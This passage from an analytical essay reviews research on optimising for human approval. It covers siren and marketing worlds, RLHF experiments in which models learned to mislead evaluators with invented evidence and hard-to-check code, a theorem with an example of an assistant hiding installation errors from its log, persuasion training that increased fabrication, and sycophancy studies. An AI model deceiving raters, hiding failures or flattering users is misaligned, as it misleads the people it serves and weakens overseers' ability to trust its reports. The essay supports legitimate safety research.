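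Collecting more comparisons raises the limit on how much selection can gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues' with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that this limit grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

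Both experiments treated the judge's verdict as the truth by definition, so they measured only how badly a reward model predicts its judge, not the errors a human panel would add. The mathematics of selection is the same for both kinds of error, but nobody has measured a curve like Gao and colleagues' for human judgements of whole lives.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The example assumed that the traps existed. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that possible futures do include such outcomes, whoever the judges are.

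His thought experiment begins with an evil superintelligence confined to answering questions. It designs future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, and if they approve of one, that world comes about. The machine has to follow every step honestly, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show. It would look for a siren world, one that seems irresistible but conceals terrible features.

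Armstrong expects the machine to find such a world because a future world is far more complex than the inspectors' "inspection criteria". These include their values, yardsticks and follow-up questions, as well as any clever plans they have for finding out what is really going on. Many very different worlds will therefore satisfy the criteria, and the machine can pick the one with the most suffering in the parts the criteria do not cover. The gap is large even in the town, where residents live through 7.3 million person-days a year and the panel hears about them in some forty conversations.

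Adding more checks doesn't change the argument. If the inspectors read a summary, then run automated tests and finally look for themselves, the machine will search for an outcome that passes all three checks.

A siren world is possible even if the evil machine never designs it. A search that ranks all possible worlds by how well they satisfy the inspectors will therefore place it near the top.

Armstrong thought that such a search would more often end in a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil and simply results from doing everything possible to look good. He asks readers to imagine two superintelligences whose worlds will be scored by an outside observer. One world contains happy, independent people under no compulsion. The other contains puppets that can appear to feel anything, and the observer can't tell them from people. The superintelligence with the puppets can raise its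 score in every way that the other can, and in many more. People who are really happy also don't spend their days displaying their happiness to a possible observer.

One reader objected that nobody could search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. The town's panel does something similar. The search doesn't need to be exhaustive either, since a planner that learns which features raise approval can work towards a high score directly. Aouad and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Marklund and others (2026), in which an agent that pursues a goal across a large enough range of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

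### Would deceptive worlds really come first?

Siren worlds should be rarer than good ones, because a siren world needs both its hidden misery and everything required to hide it, while a happy world needs only the happiness. Armstrong accepts this but argues that siren worlds are dangerous because they score highest, however rare they are.

The trap example supports him up to a point. If concealment is so difficult that only one outcome in a million is a trap, comparing 1,000 outcomes is almost perfectly safe, and the winner is worth about 3.2. But if a million outcomes are compared, the expected value falls to about −1.4. Rarer traps allow a larger search before traps become a problem, but a powerful system may be able to search very widely.

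Good worlds might score as well as the deceptive ones. Suppose that for every trap, ten outcomes worth +5 receive the same top score, and the panel breaks ties at random. The winner of a large search is then worth about 4.1 on average. Armstrong grants that wonderful worlds could outnumber siren worlds among the top contenders. He is more worried about marketing worlds, because their makers put all their effort into the score, while much of the effort of making a good world goes into things that no inspector will see.

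A commenter replied that the things people value tend to come together. An engineer who optimises a car for speed and efficiency will end up with an aerodynamic shape, and a society with excellent education, freedom and equality will probably have less crime too. Armstrong answered that some worlds can be high in both a specified good and an unspecified one, but the world with the most of the specified good may not be high in the other. A world with as many bananas as possible, for example, probably has no apples.

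Other commenters raised a stronger objection. Even if the best-looking world is not the best world, it could still be much better than average. If the inspectors' judgement is the best available guide to value, choosing a lower-scoring world should make things worse. A less thorough search might produce worlds that look less good simply because they are less good. This objection is correct in the first worked example, where the highest score is always the best choice. Armstrong's conclusion depends on a further premise, that near the top of the ranking a higher score stops being a sign of higher value.

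One commenter suggested that this may happen because, as a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the town's true value is the square root of its spending on care in millions, and that the panel's approval equals that value plus 0.1 points for every million spent on appearances. A planner with a budget of up to 25 million gains the most approval by spending it all on care. Each million beyond that gains more approval if spent on appearances.

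| Budget (millions) | Spent on care | True value | Panel's approval | True value if all spent on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 25 | 5 | 22.5 | 14.1 |

Comparing a poor town with a modestly funded one would give the panel every reason to trust its judgement. But the richest town has the highest approval and offers its residents no more than the poorest. This is a marketing world without a catastrophe, which may be the more realistic kind. Armstrong's argument does not establish whether the best-looking outcome is also terrible, which depends on what else the planner can sacrifice for approval.

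### Accepting an outcome that is good enough

Armstrong's main remedy is satisficing, which means setting a standard and choosing at random among the outcomes that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds lose their advantage because an outcome with a top score is no more likely to be chosen than one that just passes.

If the panel in the trap example accepts anything that scores above 2, about 2.27% of all outcomes are ordinary ones that pass, worth 2.37 on average. Another 0.1% are traps, which make up 4.2% of the acceptable outcomes. Choosing at random among the acceptable outcomes therefore has an expected value of 0.958 × 2.37 − 0.042 × 5, or about 2.1. This value is the same whether the panel draws on a thousand outcomes or ten million, provided that at least one passes. The expected value of best-of-N never exceeds 1.9 at any N.

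Armstrong also adopted a reader's simpler version, which is to stop at the first acceptable outcome. With a standard of 2, the panel would examine about 42 plans on average.

The standard has to be moderate, as the same calculation shows for other pass marks:

| Pass mark | Share of acceptable outcomes that are traps | Expected value of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.1 |
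| 3 | 43% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 97% | −4.7 |

One commenter found it counter-intuitive that asking for a better world could make a horrific one more likely. This follows if traps pass any test, while fewer ordinary outcomes pass as the test gets harder. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold results could describe an agent that satisfices in this way, so a very high standard is also useless when errors are heavy-tailed.

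Satisficing protects against traps but gives worse results when there are none. In the first example, where errors are independent and normal, a random choice among outcomes scoring above 2 is worth about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. Another commenter was horrified by satisficing, describing it as pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. That description is fair, but satisficing can still be sensible for someone who knows that the goal is slightly wrong and can't say where.

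A limited search works on the same principle. Armstrong imagines that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Searching 10^102 worlds would turn up about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no deceptive ones. He also suggests considering only the results of 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity. These decisions produce about 33 million possible futures, all fairly realistic.

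It is hard to know how many candidates the panel should choose from. In the trap example the best N is about 50, but that depends on traps being one in 1,000, which the panel doesn't know. Gui and colleagues choose a limit by testing the judge on outcomes whose true value is known, which is possible for mathematics problems but much harder for towns. They warn that a curve that has risen so far may not keep rising beyond the number of candidates tested. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point from the scores alone, but their method assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the correct one, which is false for the traps that matter most.

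### When satisficing fails

Satisficing protects the panel only if bad outcomes are rare among those that pass. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a flawed attempt at a benevolent AI may be much more likely than a successful one, and that the worlds a flawed one creates could look very attractive. If one outcome in 100 is a trap instead of one in 1,000, a random choice among those scoring above 2 is worth only about 0.1 on average. If one in 20 is a trap, the average falls to about −2.8.

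Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal had partly inspired the post, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation requires people to have largely solved the problem of specifying what they value. If he is right, the search will tend to become more powerful than the evaluation unless developers deliberately limit it.

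The most serious failure occurs when the system chooses which outcomes the panel sees. The value of 2.1 holds only if the acceptable outcomes are a fair sample of everything that would pass. A malicious system could present only siren worlds, and choosing among them at random would offer no protection. Armstrong conceded this when a reader raised it, and thought that satisficing might then be even worse than choosing the top-ranked world.

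This can happen even if the system isn't malicious. Suppose it drafts 10,000 plans, predicts the panel's verdicts perfectly and, to save the panel time, presents only the ten plans with the highest predicted approval. About ten of the 10,000 plans are traps, and they rank above all the others. On average, nearly nine of the ten shortlisted plans are traps, and a plan picked at random from the shortlist is worth about −3.9. The panel believes it is satisficing, but the system already optimised for its approval when it chose the shortlist.

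Armstrong considers his 25 decisions safe only under the same condition, that none of the AIs involved is trying to satisfy the inspection criteria. A panel could restore the fair sample by asking for plans drawn at random from everything the system drafted, provided the system drafted them without regard to approval. Training on past verdicts could lead the system to aim for approval from the first draft, which would undermine this method.

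## Do models trained on human feedback learn to convince instead of being right?

Choosing among finished plans can exploit only those errors in human judgment that one of the plans already triggers. Training can exploit more of them because it changes what the system produces. A model rewarded for approval may learn to give better answers, or to make its wrong answers harder to catch. Researchers can tell these results apart only on tasks where someone knows the right answers. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks in an experiment they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment's set-up that change what the results mean.

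### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, in which three to five people had settled each answer with no time limit. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

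In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

The researchers trained a separate language model for each task, with about 7 billion parameters, first to imitate good examples and then to maximize a reward. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments and a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they used the stand-in for hasty human checking described earlier, which accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests.

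People then judged the models' work from before and after this training. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The ten programmers studied computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, including some who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's verdicts.

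The evaluators judged both models on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### Approval rose without correctness

Approval went up in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 percentage points.

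| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that evaluators approved and correct outputs that they rejected. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

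Error rates rose for 71% of the readers in the first set-up, 76% in the second and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. The evidence from the programmers is statistically weaker because there were so few of them (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each group of readers).

The evaluators also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540). Readers also became more likely to approve a wrong answer with 100% confidence. When programmers approved a wrong program, they mostly did so with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were hard.

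### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. Before training, the model supported its answer with loose general reasoning. After training, it presented what looked like quotations from economic research, with gains in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

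The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even readers who checked them. The earlier version sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other by the end, which readers easily noticed. The trained version argued for the same answer throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. The earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions.

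In one puzzle about a list of 1s and −1s, the earlier program put its main step in a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily spot the mistake. The trained model's program had no such function, so the evaluator wrote tests instead. The program passed them all and looked better to the evaluator than the earlier one, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

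### Training on the right answers instead

To test whether the reward signal had made the models misleading, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the signal. People judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than in the main experiment. Training no longer rewarded the question-answering model for improving its arguments, and readers often marked its answers "unsure". Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not make the models so misleading, and flaws in the original signal contributed.

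The researchers also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had tested this method on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the request. In those tests, the probe ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

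The probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, even after they tried to improve it. This may be because a model can write a flawed program without internally representing the flaw, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. A probe that detects deception planted by researchers will not necessarily detect errors that arise in training.

### What the re-examination found

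Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this account in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They planned to build on the experiment and first reran the question-answering task with the general reward model and the original code. The reward model's score again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the published model from before reinforcement learning chose B 88.5% of the time.

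The reason was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to compare the full and shortened stories. It judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones contained too little information to settle the question, so the model in training usually had to guess.

The reward model had even less information, because it received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, and none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. Since neither model had enough information to determine the right answer, the model being trained could raise its score mainly by arguing better, and inventing quotations carried no penalty.

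To fix the set-up, the researchers gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model give its reasoning before its answer, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, training improved both the score and the accuracy.

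Missing text can't fully explain the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to it. In a further run, they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern did not return. The choice of model or the instructions must also have played a part, and Chandna and colleagues did not test which. The run also doesn't rule out a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, because no people judged its arguments.

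In the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubted that the limit caused most of the effect, but they did not repeat the training, so they cannot say how much it contributed.

Their own evidence is limited because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Each repaired run took eight powerful processors about three days, which was more than their academic budget could easily support. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

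### The reply, and what survives

When Chandna and colleagues first posted their findings in December 2025, they included a reply from the original team. The team said the flawed reward models were a deliberate part of the design, because real judges often can't check a long article in the time they have. Earlier research on debate between AI systems had also used judges who could not read the whole text. The team added that common training software shortens texts too, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. The team stood by the word "unintended" because nobody had instructed the models to deceive people, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it.

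The reply is right that a reward can be easy to exploit without anyone intending deception. It is less convincing when it defends the claim that the experiment followed a "standard RLHF pipeline". The original paper does not mention the cuts, and readers would reasonably have assumed that a model answering questions about a story had access to it. A hurried judge who has the article is also in a better position than a reward model that never receives it, because the judge can at least look up a suspicious quotation.

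The re-examination gives no reason to doubt that readers approved 65% or 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, up from 41% or 47%. The readers had the passages, so arguments a model had learned while training against an automatic judge also worked on people who had more information than the judge. That is a useful finding about persuasion, but the percentages should not be taken as estimates of what happens when a company trains a chatbot with a sound set-up.

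The programming result is less weakened, because most puzzle descriptions were complete and the two-test signal was designed to imitate how people check programs. It is still based on ten evaluators and one hand-made signal.

Both teams' experiments also suggest that a model is more likely to learn to be right when it can find the right answer and its judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues found much less misleading output when they rewarded true correctness, and Chandna and colleagues found that accuracy rose when the model and its judge could both read the story.

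### Raters who see only part of what happened

When the judge can't tell the difference, training can lead to deceptive inflation or overjustification, the two faults described earlier from *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The paper's proof assumes a single rater who cares about the right things and reasons sensibly, but sees only some of what the system did. The rater averages the value of everything that could have produced what they saw, weighting each possibility by how likely it seems. This average is the approval *A* defined earlier, and the true value is *V*.

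Whenever *A* is higher than *V*, the rater overestimates the outcome, and whenever it is lower, the rater underestimates it. Averaged over everything a policy does,

*A − V = average overestimate − average underestimate*

Training on the ratings produces the policy with the highest average *A*. Suppose neither this policy nor the best policy, the one with the highest average *V*, is best by both standards. The trained policy then has a higher average *A* and a lower average *V* than the best policy, so its average *A* − *V* is larger. The equation allows this only if the rater overestimates the trained policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation), underestimates it less (overjustification), or both.

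Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more about what the student did, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next.

In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads only a log. The assistant first installs some drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install a second package, CUDA, which earns another 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. A hidden failure loses an extra *r* points, because people dislike having information hidden from them.

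If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried or failed and hid it. Let *h* be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. A visible failure leaves a total of −4 points, and the rater values the silent log at 1 − *h*(5 + *r*). Hiding failures therefore earns more approval whenever

*h < 5 / (5 + r)*

With *r* = 1, honest logging scores higher only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a failure occurred when the log shows none, and few people would be that suspicious.

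The table uses the same formulas with *r* = 1. In the first case, the installation works half the time and the rater is trusting (*h* = 20%). In the second, it works a fifth of the time and the rater is very suspicious (*h* = 90%).

| What the assistant does after the drivers | True value, trusting rater | Approval, trusting rater | True value, suspicious rater | Approval, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
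| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

The trusting rater teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The suspicious rater prevents that, but teaches the assistant to attempt a CUDA installation that will probably fail and to leave the attempt visible in the log. Stopping would be the best choice in this case, but the suspicious rater would take a log that ends there as a sign of a cover-up.

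Making the rater more or less trusting doesn't always help. In another example, the installer for the NumPy package prints errors when it fails but prints nothing when it succeeds, so skipping the installation produces the same log as succeeding. A trusting rater gives credit when no output appears, so the assistant learns to skip the installation and avoid the risk of a visible error. A less trusting rater pushes it to print a long record of success that people would rather not read. The assistant doesn't learn to install the package quietly at any level of trust, even though the rater wants this.

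Developers could instead try to correct for what the rater can't see. The paper tests this in four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs are known exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, different values would have produced the same ratings, so no amount of feedback could have revealed which values were right. With real raters, developers would also have to work out what those raters assume about the things they can't see.

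The theorem shows which kinds of failure must occur under its assumptions, but not how large they will be. The paper predicts that practical problems will be at least as bad, because real people are less rational than the rater in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on what the system says about it. But the town's panel reads reports the system writes, which gives the system more ways to create a false impression.

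### What training for persuasion does

A chatbot trained on ratings learns other things besides persuasion, such as following instructions. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model almost entirely to persuade. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three chances to address the court. Its reward was the increase in the court's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

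Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the court in place of human listeners. It could not see the evidence list, so it had to rely on what the prosecutor told it. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty.

In the harder version, the court began with a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller of two prosecutor models raised this by 49 percentage points on average, and the larger by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. During training, claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

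The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and increasingly told the court what it ought to believe. They invented more when the court was harder to convince. A prosecutor trained against a court that started at 50% used false information in 73% of trials, compared with nearly all trials when the court started at 10%. This behavior carried over to tasks outside the training, where the models had to persuade someone to view a house or take nutrition advice.

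In 8,800 trials, Wei and colleagues found that logical argument, like invention, was associated with larger changes in belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of convincing the court, and training strengthened whichever ones worked.

The models did not always seem to recognise their own inventions as false. In one case, about a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, a prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported a ghost that night, which was not in the evidence. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims of this kind and asked whether they were true. Later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions had, and all versions made more mistakes when questioned in the role of prosecutor. Training had apparently made the models worse at recognising false claims, as well as making them produce more.

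Models taught to spot inventions became almost perfect at it, but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Penalizing each forbidden tactic cut their use by more than half. However, the prosecutors then became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, and the penalty reduced bullying more than falsehood. The penalty also required a judge with access to the evidence list, which the court did not have.

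This is clear evidence about what a reward for being believed can do to small language models, but weaker evidence about people, who might notice a sixth suspicious claim where a language model does not, or might be easier to fool in other ways. The same listener model also counted the forbidden tactics, so anything it missed could have affected both the rewards and the count. A prosecutor also has to argue for one side whatever the truth, whereas a chatbot can often win approval by giving the right answer.

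### From checkable answers to wellbeing

The argument about raters who see only part of what happened applies directly to wellbeing, because its equation assumes only a true value and a judgement based on incomplete evidence. A panel that learns about a town of twenty thousand people through reports and forty conversations is in a similar position to a rater who sees only a software log. If few patients on a hospital ward complain, for example, they may be comfortable, or the staff may have discouraged complaints.

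The experiments add evidence that training can lead models to find and exploit such gaps even when no one intends it. They also suggest that a model that learns to persuade the judge used in training can persuade other judges too, as models trained with Wen and colleagues' reward models persuaded human readers. A system trained on one panel's votes might therefore also mislead an independent panel checking it. No one has tested this for judgements about how people live.

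The size of the effect is conjecture. Three minutes with a story is very different from a week in a town, and people know much more about human life than about a stranger's Python program. A visitor may sense that something is wrong without being able to point to a false statement. But a system that runs the town controls far more of what the visitor sees than a chatbot controls in a single answer.

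As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness. Nobody can repeat that control for a town, because wellbeing has no answer key. It would require a reliable measure of how well residents' lives are going, and such a measure would make the panel largely unnecessary. If approval rose every year, the designers would have no direct way to tell improvement from persuasion.

The fix that worked for reading questions is also only partly available to inspectors. Chandna and colleagues could give the judge the whole story, which contained the answer. Inspectors could get health records, unannounced access and private interviews, all of which should make a false impression harder to maintain. But the three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health saw the same text and still disagreed about what made a reply good. Better access would help a panel of inspectors find out what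 is happening in the town, but they would still have to decide whether the residents are living well.

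## Raters reward agreement, and some can be singled out

People can have all the facts and still misjudge a reply, because they like to be agreed with. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding knows more about the friendship than the chatbot does, but may still prefer the reply that takes their side. Researchers call a reply sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them.

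### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on feedback makes a model more sycophantic. They consider requests from users who hold a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Before this training, the model endorses the belief with probability *p*. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of every reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward model's score for the reply and *β* is the strength of training, which sets how far the model may move from its original behaviour to gain a higher score. The new probability of endorsing the belief is

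*p′ = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)*

where *m₁* is the average of e^(βr) over the endorsing replies and *m₀* is the same average over the correcting ones. Training increases agreement exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*.

Suppose that raters who compare an endorsing reply with a correcting one choose the endorsing reply 60% of the time. By the formula that reward models use, it then scores about 0.41 points higher. If all replies of the same kind have the same score, *m₁*/*m₀* equals 1.5^β. A model that endorsed false beliefs 20% of the time before training would change as follows:

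| Strength of training (*β*) | Share of replies that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A 60–40 preference can therefore produce a model that agrees almost every time, because training favours the higher score instead of matching the proportions of the votes. A model that seldom endorses false beliefs at the start is safer. If it starts at 1% instead of 20%, it reaches only 7% when *β* is 5, but still 37% when *β* is 10.

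Real replies vary in quality, so strong and weak training can have opposite effects. Suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is unusually tactful and scores 3. Endorsing replies have the higher average, and weak training (*β* = 0.5) raises their share from 20% to 23%. Strong training (*β* = 2) gives much more weight to the highest-scoring replies and cuts the share to 4%. The reverse can happen if a few flattering replies score higher than anything else.

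Knowing which kind of reply raters usually prefer is also not enough to tell which kind scores higher on average, because lopsided votes have a large effect on scores. For example, if 95% of endorsing replies win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only one in 10,000, then endorsing replies win 57% of all comparisons but have a slightly lower average score than corrections.

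Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, users who rate replies to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent annotators do, but they have not tested this. In the town, this effect would make a resident's rating of advice about their own quarrel less trustworthy than a stranger's, even though the resident knows far more about it.

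Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated new replies and selected the highest-scoring one, having more candidates to choose from increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

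As a remedy, the researchers derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the 60–40 example, a penalty of 0.41 points keeps endorsement at 20%. The researchers have not tried the penalty in training. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a model might learn to fool, and someone who knows which of the user's beliefs are false. Identifying false beliefs is feasible for trivia but much harder for personal judgments, such as whether the user was right to leave a marriage.

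Shapira and colleagues also see their results as a reason to consider feedback from written rules or from other models, which might avoid the raters' bias. But models can be poor judges too, because they can give in to pressure to agree. Wu had language models choose the better of two answers, then correctly reminded them of their choice while pressing them to change it. The thirteen models with clean results gave way at a median rate of 91%.

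### Advice about other people

A flattering reply is harder to expose when the question is about how to treat other people than when it is about facts, which a user can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions of the first kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 widely used models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted how often each endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

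On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper gives the models' average as 48% higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper uses the same measure for a comparison in which the human rate is zero. That comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about lying, forging a signature and other harmful conduct.

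The figures for advice and harmful conduct include only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model gave such replies to 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so the 47% is the rate of approval among clear replies to the harmful statements, not among all replies to them.

The choice of human comparison is also open to dispute. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the use of highly rated online comments and expert responses as the baseline. Cheng and colleagues accepted in their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had reported similar results in the original paper with paid online workers as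 the judges.

Their experiments on what sycophancy does to people don't depend on that choice. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other half talked to one that disapproved.

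The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
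| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Repair" included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the difference.

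A warm, humanlike tone made no detectable difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement of the conflict. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People rated the supposedly human replies as better and more trustworthy, but those replies did not sway them detectably more than the ones labelled as AI. Some described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair". Those who considered their adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its flattery, so a warning label is unlikely to be enough.

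In the imagined conflicts, the affirming replies raised approval while moving people away from the forum's verdict. The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have deserved support, and the disapproving model may have made some feel guilty for no good reason. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition and can't separate the harm done by flattery from the effect of criticism. They also measured intentions straight after one exchange and didn't check whether people later apologised.

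### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added the missing comparison with an ordinary assistant. They tested one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, without instructions and with three different sets of instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first and disagree when it had reason to, while remaining respectful. They told a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and voice disagreement very gently, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

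The researchers first tested all four versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. They also gave each version 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides, to see how often it cleared both parties of blame.

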